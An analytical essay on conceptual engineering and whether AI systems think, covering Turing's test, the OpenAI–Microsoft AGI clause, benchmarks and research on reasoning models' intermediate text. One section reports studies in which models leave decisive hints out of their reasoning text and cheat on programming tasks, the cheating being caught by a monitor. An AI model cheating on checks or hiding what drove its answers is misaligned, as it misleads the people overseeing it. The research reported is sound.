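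### Strawson's objection

In a 1963 essay, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can't solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. Someone puzzled by a concept they already have gets no help from a different one, and to offer it is "to change the subject". Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

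Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs a very thin slice of tissue uses a microtome, an instrument made for that purpose. On Carnap's view, redefining a word for more exact work is a similar choice of tool and does not evade the problem.

This is a good reply when people know what they need the word for. Suppose a sailor asks whether whales are fish because he wants to know whether they have to come up for air. A zoologist who answers by talking about gills has not changed the subject. But people who ask whether a machine thinks often can't say what they want to find out, or they want to know whether it has experiences. An exact concept that leaves out experience would not help them, even if it were useful to an engineer.

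### Who can change a concept

Philosophers now use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing concepts and deliberately changing them. They disagree about how much control anyone has over the result.

In *Gender and Race* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what we want our concepts of gender and race to do, and proposes definitions meant to help fight injustice. She roughly defines a woman as someone whom society subordinates because it takes her to have a female body. Critics have pointed out that a powerful queen might not count as a woman under this definition. Haslanger accepts that her definition differs from what most people have in mind, because she wants to draw attention to the subordination and end it. She thinks it is up to us to decide what gender and race are.

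Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), doubts that we have this kind of control. He argues that a word's meaning depends on its history, on what experts say and on what people have applied it to, and that nobody oversees all of this. The name "Madagascar" is a standard example of an unplanned change. It originally referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo is supposed to have applied it to the island by mistake. Cappelen still thinks we should try to improve our concepts, although we will rarely know whether we have succeeded.

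The two are closer than they first seem, since Haslanger doesn't suppose that a philosopher can change how millions of people speak by publishing a definition. People also have more control over the meanings of some words than others. Astronomers could redefine "planet" because most other people defer to them about planets, but no profession has the same authority over "think".

### Turing's question against the four conditions

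Turing did not claim the authority to redefine "thinks", since he replaced the question "Can machines think?" and left the word alone. But we can still treat "does well in the imitation game" as a replacement for "thinks" and see what he gained and lost.

The new concept does badly on similarity. Most adults who can type would count as thinkers under both concepts, but toddlers and people who share no language with the interrogator would not count as thinkers under the new one. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because whales differ from salmon in most ways except where they live, but there is no comparable reason to stop counting toddlers as thinkers.

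The game does better on exactness, because nobody has to interpret the word "think" to count an interrogator's mistakes. But the rules don't specify who the interrogators are, how much they know about computers or how long they have.

The game does poorly on fruitfulness by Carnap's standard. It has led to contests and a huge literature, but to few general laws about the things that do well in it. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, and this barely made the news. By then people had been talking to chatbots for years, and they learned little from a pass.

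The game is also simple, since anyone can learn it in a minute, but this is the condition that matters least.

Turing's treatment of the word "machine" is a much better explication. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including methods whose results the engineers could not fully explain, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring that the engineers all be of one sex, but rejected this because they might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell. He therefore settled on digital computers, which had prompted the interest in thinking machines. The new concept is exact, because a table can list what such a computer will do in each of its states. It is also fruitful, because digital computers can mimic one another, so a result about one can apply to them all.

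### The general-intelligence clause

People who sign a contract can define its words almost however they like. For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement that depended on the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not mention minds or thinking, so it avoids many of the disputes about them. But it is not very precise, because it does not specify how autonomous a system must be or who would compare it with people, job by job.

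When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as the charter, but in the singular, as "a highly autonomous system". The difference could have mattered, because a large collection of specialised programs might together meet the charter's definition, while the contract seems to require a single system that does most of the work.

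Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that companies need a more concrete definition of AGI if so much depends on the word. He quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

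On 28 October 2025, the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

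Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 in any case, and would now cover models developed after AGI.

OpenAI could therefore no longer end the payments just by declaring success. But the announcement gave the panel no criteria, and Scientific American asked how the experts would decide. A panel can reach a verdict on a vague word, as a jury does when it decides whether a driver took "reasonable care". This panel would have had to find out what the system could do and choose how much was enough, and that choice could have moved a great deal of money from one company to the other.

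The panel appears to have lost its role six months later. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms under which it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from this that the clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

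### Making a question testable

Brockman was speaking at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users would first have to decide which definition he meant, because OpenAI has used both the charter's and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which appears in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

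ARC Prize, an organisation that makes tests for AI, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To test part of this ability, it built ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to find out both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions people needed to complete each level. It expected that AI systems, even when they succeeded, would need more actions than people.

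ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this expectation was wrong. In one set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize could discover its mistake because it had replaced a vague question about intelligence with one about the number of actions used. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and cover only part of what its definition of AGI requires.

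Even an exact test leaves some choices open, such as what a system may carry forward between moves. ARC Prize publishes Astra's best scores under two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning.

A definition makes a claim testable only if people fix it before they see the result. In 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" when the time came. They avoided the word "AGI", but defining the target that late would make it easy to choose a definition that their system already meets.

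### Settling a question by stipulation

A definition can also settle a question without anyone learning more about the thing in dispute. If AGI is defined as any system that can earn $100 billion in profit, financial accounts could show that a system is AGI. A system that did a few jobs very profitably might qualify, while one that did every job better than people might not, if rivals sold equally good systems and drove the price down.

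This need not be a fault in a contract, since the companies mainly needed to know when certain rights and payments would end. Lawmakers give words special meanings for similar reasons. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 an appeal court ruled that this allowed the state to protect four species of bumblebee. The ruling mattered a great deal to almond growers, who had challenged the protection, but it did not show that bees are fish in the ordinary sense. In the same way, $100 billion in profit would have shown that OpenAI had met a term of its contract, but not that its systems could do most people's jobs.

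### Proving the weak claim and advertising the strong one

Brockman closed the Astra briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Altman had similarly retreated from his statement to Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", as *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports.

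It is hard to see what evidence could refute a claim about a spiritual concept. The charter's definition is much more demanding, and readers could easily think Brockman meant that definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and he quoted the charter's definition in the same sentence. On the same day, Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

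The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this pattern after a type of medieval castle, the motte and bailey. The owner lives in the pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and retreats to the tower on its mound, the motte, when someone attacks. An advertiser could use this pattern with Hauser's pocket calculator, by proving that it thinks in Rapaport's minimal sense and then selling it as a thinking machine.

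Brockman made clear that he was giving a personal opinion, and Astra's results are impressive on any definition. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) found that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore announced an era of AGI without the figures that bear most directly on its own definition, though the omission does not show that Astra would have done badly.

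The announcement also had fewer consequences for OpenAI than it might have had a year earlier. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the April agreement and Brockman's welcome. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and if the panel had agreed, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would have ended. We can't tell whether Brockman would have spoken differently while the clause was in force, but he mentioned that it was gone when he explained what he meant.

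### Bender on "artificial intelligence"

A few days before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the older and broader term "artificial intelligence" was also a marketing term, even in its first use.

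The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal he wrote with three colleagues to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender argues that they needed a label that would appeal to a funder, cover problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and set their work apart from cybernetics, the rival field associated with Norbert Wiener. She holds that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, translate text, play chess or match photographs of faces. She argues that giving all of these one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do anything.

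Bender may well be right about the motive, but a name that began as marketing can still refer to something. According to the sagas, Erik the Red chose the name "Greenland" to attract settlers, and it still names a real island. Bender herself says that "artificial intelligence" names a research field, which has held its own conferences since 1969. A field's name can be useful even if the field covers more than one subject, as "medicine" covers both vaccines and hip replacements.

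The Dartmouth proposal also made a substantive conjecture, which Bender quotes, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can be made to simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture avoided the need to support it or define its terms. But researchers often begin with a conjecture they can't yet support, and the name McCarthy chose for the field doesn't affect whether this one is true.

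Her point about separate systems was stronger in the past. A chess program and a face-matching program are different things, and success with one is little evidence of success with the other. But OpenAI has shown Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, and says the same model can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. That range is real and not just an effect of the name, though it doesn't show that Astra learns as flexibly as a person does.

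The charge is fairer against sellers who use the name "artificial intelligence" to gain credibility from other people's successes. One of Bender's examples is software that its makers say can tell from a photograph of a person's face whether they are a criminal. A language model's ability to do mathematics doesn't make that claim more believable. A police force considering the software would do better to ignore the name and ask how often the software is wrong.

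## Language models described as thinking before they answer

AI companies have also made "thinking" the name of a product feature. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that the company said "thinks before it answers". Google followed in December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and in February 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an "extended thinking" mode. The feature is easy to describe without the word. Before answering, the model writes intermediate text, sometimes several pages long, in which it may try one approach, drop it and try another.

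On the companies' own pages, "thinking" mostly refers to this text or to the computing time it takes. Anthropic let customers set a "thinking budget", a limit on tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the word most literally. The training prompt for its R1-Zero model, published in January 2025, describes an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and puts this process between two markers labelled "think". Anything between the markers counted as thinking, whatever its content. Anthropic was more cautious and warned at the launch that the text might not reflect what was happening inside its model.

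Someone who sees the word "thinking" on a screen could take it to imply any of these claims:

- The text is useful, because the model gives better answers when it writes it.
- The text reports the process that produced the answer.
- Writing the text is thinking.

Writing out steps before answering may improve a language model's answer, but the steps don't necessarily show how the model reached it. Similarly, humming may help a person do a crossword without showing how they found the answers.

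### How the text helps and how training rewards it

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token, which limits how much it can calculate if it has to answer at once. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can multiply 47 by 36 by writing that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then adding them to get 1,692. The model can use each partial result when it calculates later tokens, much as Turing's human computer could resume a calculation from a note.

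At first, users had to ask for this. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that models solved more problems if the prompt contained worked examples, a technique they called "chain of thought". Developers now train models to write such text unprompted. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the method using DeepSeek's R1 as their example:

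1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. It writes many attempts, each with intermediate text and an answer.
3. The program checks the answers.
4. Training adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

The program does not check the steps, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

The method works. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on a difficult maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training, while its intermediate text grew much longer. More recently, GPT-6 Astra did far better in the ARC Prize games when the set-up preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

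DeepSeek took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the training method favours long texts, because it divides the reward equally among the tokens. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, each token in a 100-token attempt loses a hundredth of a point, but each token in a 1,000-token attempt loses only a thousandth. Some of the extra length may therefore come from how the training divides the penalty.

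### Apple's puzzles

The best-known criticism of the label is Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move three disks, you move the top two to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the two back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

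"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, a similar model without the extra training. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, the models without intermediate text did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the intermediate text helped. Beyond a certain size, every model failed almost every time. Just before that point, the models that wrote intermediate text began to write less of it, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

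These results show that the text helped these models only on puzzles of medium difficulty. Failing at a hard puzzle doesn't support the stronger conclusion the title suggests, that the models were not really thinking. Few people could list the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake, and nobody would conclude from a mistake that they had not been thinking.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the full solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Their performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing, where actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues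 suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the experiments had mostly measured how much the models could write. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) He estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. The last column of the table shows a model's chance of finishing without a mistake if it got each move right 99% of the time.

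| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically none |

A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks, but the models were already failing at about eight. Lawsen accepts this in a revised version and argues that the models chose to stop early, quoting one model's output that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revision that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A decision to shorten the answer would not explain a wrong move.

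Lawsen is right about River Crossing. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, and the original study counted the models as failing when they didn't solve these cases. The Apple team has since dropped them, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, but points out that the models were mostly failing at River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, although he admits he ran too few trials. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses that the models could have remembered. Writing a procedure is also a different skill from following it for hundreds of steps, which is what Apple tested.

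Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had difficulty at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth that brought them no closer to the solution.

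In River Crossing, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but the method is simple: one pair ferries the others over, one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So neither the length of the answer nor the number of pairs explains the failures in this puzzle.

### Small errors that add up

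The last column of the table suggests that occasional errors could explain the collapse. A model with a small chance of error at each step will do well on short puzzles and almost always fail on long ones, even if it uses the right method throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop a more realistic version of this idea. They found that independent mistakes at a fixed rate, as in the table, do not fit the data well. In their account, the errors arise in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. These errors build up in proportion to the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once they pass a threshold. The resulting formula has only two adjustable numbers. It fitted most of the results from eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5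 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, though it failed completely in one case. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.)

Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out chance by making R1 always pick the most probable token, and R1 still failed at eight disks. This removes only the randomness in picking tokens, but if Raju and Netrapalli are right, the error arises earlier, when the model calculates the probabilities.

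Newer models have had similar trouble. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They reported sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size, and found that longer intermediate text did not reliably help. They expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and took a sudden drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But they also calculated that small, independent errors would produce a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so a sudden drop can't show whether a model is reasoning or only matching patterns.

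*LEAD* (2026) gives models the solution strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asks for both the move and the resulting position at every step. Researchers can then see whether a model picked the wrong move or got the resulting position wrong. All these results are for particular models and don't show how GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models would do.

### Mazes with somebody else's notes

The puzzle scores don't show whether the intermediate text describes how a model reached its answer. This is hard to check for a model like R1, because people can read its pages of ordinary language in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every line.

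Each problem was a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The intermediate text recorded the steps of A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore. It repeatedly takes the square with the lowest total of steps already walked plus rows and columns still to go, and adds that square's open neighbours to the list. The record includes each square that A\* adds to the list or finishes with.

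The researchers trained three models on 500,000 mazes each. The first saw only mazes and correct routes, and the second also saw the A\* records. The third saw records too, but the researchers had shuffled them, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the models found a correct route this often:

| Intermediate text in training | Correct routes |
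|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Records of the right maze | 79.9% |
| Records of the wrong maze | 83.3% |

The third model's text can't be a report of how it found a path, because it describes a search through a different maze. Yet the text helped as much as a correct record did. On more open, cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled records did much better than the one trained on correct records, scoring 89.1% against 56.2%.

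It is unclear why the nonsense helps, but the extra tokens may simply let the model do more computation. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that a mixture of right and wrong records worked less well than either kind alone, which suggests that consistency matters more than truth in the training text.

They then trained the models further, rewarding them only for correct routes. For the model that had learned from correct records of the cave-like mazes, the share of correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a fully valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding only the answers can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while making the text it writes before them less accurate.

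The experiment shows only that intermediate text can help without making sense. It does not show that R1's text is nonsense, because the models tested were small and learned to copy records the researchers had chosen. Their text was also sometimes reliable. On mazes like those in its training, the model that learned from correct records wrote a valid record for 97.7% of its correct routes. In a separate test with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the figure was as low as 51.8%.

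### Hints that models leave out

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) examined much larger models for omissions in their intermediate text. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason, and the researchers checked whether the intermediate text mentioned it. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude's text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

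The study is good evidence that the text can leave out something that decided the answer, but not that the rest of the text is false. Copying a hint also takes no working out, and a model may be less able to leave things out when it can't solve a problem without writing down the steps. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers used a second model to look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught far more cheating when it could read the first model's intermediate text, which sometimes stated the plan to cheat outright. So the text sometimes reports what a model is about to do, but a reader with only the text can't easily tell when it has left something out.

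People also leave things out when they explain their choices. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. The shoppers were thinking, even though they described it poorly. Whether a model mentions a hint doesn't show whether it is thinking.

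### Whether to keep the word

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling the text a model produces before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". Their main worry is that these words encourage people to judge the answer by reading that text. In an experiment they describe, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, even a wrong one, if they saw the text or a summary of it. They don't claim that the text never makes sense, and they leave aside whether it amounts to human-like reasoning.

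They also object to reading the text as if a person had written it. DeepSeek had emphasized an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero seemed to have a sudden insight in the middle of a problem. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. They argue that the model has no such inner state, and that the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input. That argument is hasty, because one more token can greatly change what the network computes next. But they are right that the word alone is not evidence of an insight, since a model trained on millions of people's "aha"s could produce one anywhere.

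A researcher who knows all this could keep saying "thinking" without doing harm, but a product's label is for people who don't know it. Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret a machine, from "anthropomimesis", which is designing it with human-like cues. Putting "thinking" above a block of text looks like anthropomimesis. The text under the label may not even be the intermediate text. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer show users the original, and OpenAI's o1 sometimes gave a tidied summary instead.

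Liu, Xia and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with Thoughtful AI*, readily describe AI as having thoughts. They say a thought, unlike a response, is unfinished, may be fragmentary and need not be meant for anyone else. A model's intermediate text fits that description well. They want software to show such drafts early, so that someone planning a party can mention the vegan guests before the program chooses a steakhouse. In one of their systems, a chatbot in a group conversation keeps drafting remarks in the background and makes one only if it seems worth making. People preferred this to an ordinary chatbot in 82% of conversations. The idea of a "thought" is clearly fruitful for designers, and fruitfulness is one of Carnap's requirements for a new concept, but the preference doesn't show that the chatbot thinks in any older sense.

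There is also some evidence that models resemble people. A 2025 study in the journal PNAS found that models tend to write more on the kinds of problem that take people longer. Others have disputed what this means, and the maze models are a reason for caution. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of a model's text with the amount of searching that A\* needed, and found a close match on familiar mazes but none on an unfamiliar kind. A similar model often wrote extremely long records for a grid with no walls, where the route is obvious.

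If both sides stopped using the word "thought", they could agree that the text comes before the answer, is unfinished and often improves the result. They might still disagree about whether a user can follow or correct a model by reading the text, but experiments can settle that question.

No experiment of this kind shows whether writing the text is thinking. When a woman works out 47 × 36 on paper, we say that she is thinking, not the figures on the page, because of what we suppose is going on in her while she writes. If a language model thinks, it presumably does so in the computation that produces each token, so it might also be thinking when it answers immediately, with the "thinking" mode switched off.

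## Whether language models think

One way to argue that language models don't think is to define "thought" and prove that the models have none. Philosophers have more often started from general claims about thinkers, such as that anything that thinks mostly responds well to its evidence, and asked whether language models fit them. These claims are harder to establish than a definition, but they can be wrong, so the two sides can argue about whether they are true.

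### A proof from a definition

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) begins with a game of rock, paper, scissors. A user asks a chatbot to choose one of the three and keep it secret. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. If a person had picked rock, something in their head would already determine the answer. Jahrens and Martinetz call such hidden information a "thought" if it influences the output and is not determined by the observable input. They add the second condition to exclude reflexes, habits and personal biases.

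Hidden information is the amount an observer who already knows the conversation would learn about the answer by looking inside the player. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are equally likely. The observer's uncertainty is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a person has picked rock, looking inside removes all of that uncertainty, so the hidden information is 1.58 bits. A language model calculates its internal state from the conversation by a fixed procedure, so an observer who knows the model and the conversation learns nothing more by looking inside, and the hidden information is zero.

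The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion comes almost entirely from the definition of thought, which excludes anything whose internal state follows from its input. Under this definition, if a woman always multiplies 25 by 20 by doubling 25 and adding a zero, the 50 she holds in mind is not a thought, because the question determines it. The definition also implies that a closed box with a coin inside has a one-bit thought about heads or tails when someone shakes it.

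Jahrens and Martinetz propose to fix language models by putting a random number at the start of each conversation and training the model to make choices that stay consistent with it. But the number is part of the model's input, and if we count it as observable, the proof applies to the repaired model too.

Jahrens and Martinetz also make a claim that doesn't depend on how we define thinking: a chatbot that says it has chosen a move in rock-paper-scissors may not have settled on one, because if we rerun the conversation from that point, it may answer "rock" once and "paper" the next time. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to predict what all the people who might be having the conversation would say, instead of what one of them would. This is a real difference from a person who has chosen. A model that writes intermediate text could avoid the problem by writing "rock" where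 the user can't see it, as long as the model can still read that text on the next turn.

### The argument from rationality

The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because if ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational. The second premise is about what sort of thinker ChatGPT would be if it did think, so accepting it does not mean accepting that ChatGPT thinks.

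In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the argument in detail before replying to it. A thinker counts as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. People can meet this standard despite their well-known biases.

To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine a thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence. It might see rain on the window and come to believe that it is Tuesday, or hear a phone ring and come to believe that the soup is cold. They say it would be better to suppose that this is not a thinker at all. They don't claim that the premise is true by definition, so a good enough counterexample could refute it.

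Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that a language model's evidence would always be about patterns of tokens, such as that "Paris" often follows "The capital of France is". If the model concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing the word "Paris" with the city. Stoljar and Zhang accept that the model could instead draw correct conclusions about words alone, but then it would be reasoning about tokens and not about France.

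This premise is weaker than it looks, because facts about words are often good evidence about the world. A traveller who gets off a train and sees "Paris" on every sign can reasonably conclude that she is there. Most of us know that Paris is the capital of France only because other people have said or written so. The traveller also relies on a belief that station signs are usually right. Stoljar and Zhang would need to show that nothing in a language model has the same role as that belief. One test would be whether a model relies less on a claim when it comes from a novel or an unreliable witness.

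### Whether bad reasoning is still reasoning

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that if a language model is irrational, it thinks, because anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, and making inferences, even incorrect ones, is thinking.

The second step needs a defence, because an adjective can cancel the noun it goes with. Kosher bacon is not bacon. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a maths teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong does not conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also show that the step holds on three rival theories of what inference is. On one of them, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, an animal can infer by judging that a situation resembles earlier ones. Some lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. If a storm leaves the sand slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe, a lioness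 may attack anyway and get kicked in the head. On Buckner's theory, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

The argument about incorrect inferences is convincing for a single inference, but the system in Stoljar and Zhang's example gets every inference wrong. A chess player can make an illegal move and still be playing chess, but someone who made only illegal moves would not be playing. Stoljar and Zhang can say that, similarly, a system that never responds correctly to evidence isn't reasoning at all, even badly. The argument therefore doesn't refute their first premise.

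Gottlieb and colleagues have a better objection. They argue that something can be neither rational nor irrational, which they call "arational". A rock is arational because it doesn't think, but they suggest that a language model might be arational and still think, by association.

### Thinking by association

If the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, one idea has called up another because the two are linked in your memory. Gottlieb and colleagues count this as thinking because you would say "That made me think of lawyers", even though you haven't concluded anything about them. When you infer that the ground is wet because it rained last night, by contrast, your belief about the rain supports your belief about the ground.

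Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can change them. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic dish of fish soaked in lye, and vomits. The smell now makes them feel sick, and learning that somebody had poisoned that particular plate won't help much. Extinction, in which the person repeatedly meets the smell without falling ill, can weaken the link. So can counterconditioning, in which the smell comes to go with something pleasant. An inference, by contrast, should respond to reasons. Someone who infers that the ground is wet should stop believing it on learning that a tarpaulin covered the ground all night. If only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a step in someone's thinking, they conclude that the step is probably associative.

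They then consider four ways to change what a language model does.

- **More training on text.** A model that has seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it then trains on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely meet, it will stop. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as extinction.
- **Training on people's ratings.** A model that tells users "That's a stupid question" gets low scores and gradually stops saying it. They class this as counterconditioning.
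- **Changing a setting.** The "temperature" setting controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens. They compare changing it to putting electrodes in a brain, which can alter what someone thinks without revealing whether they were inferring or associating before.
- **Chatting.** A user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and it stops calling Baltimore the capital of Texas.

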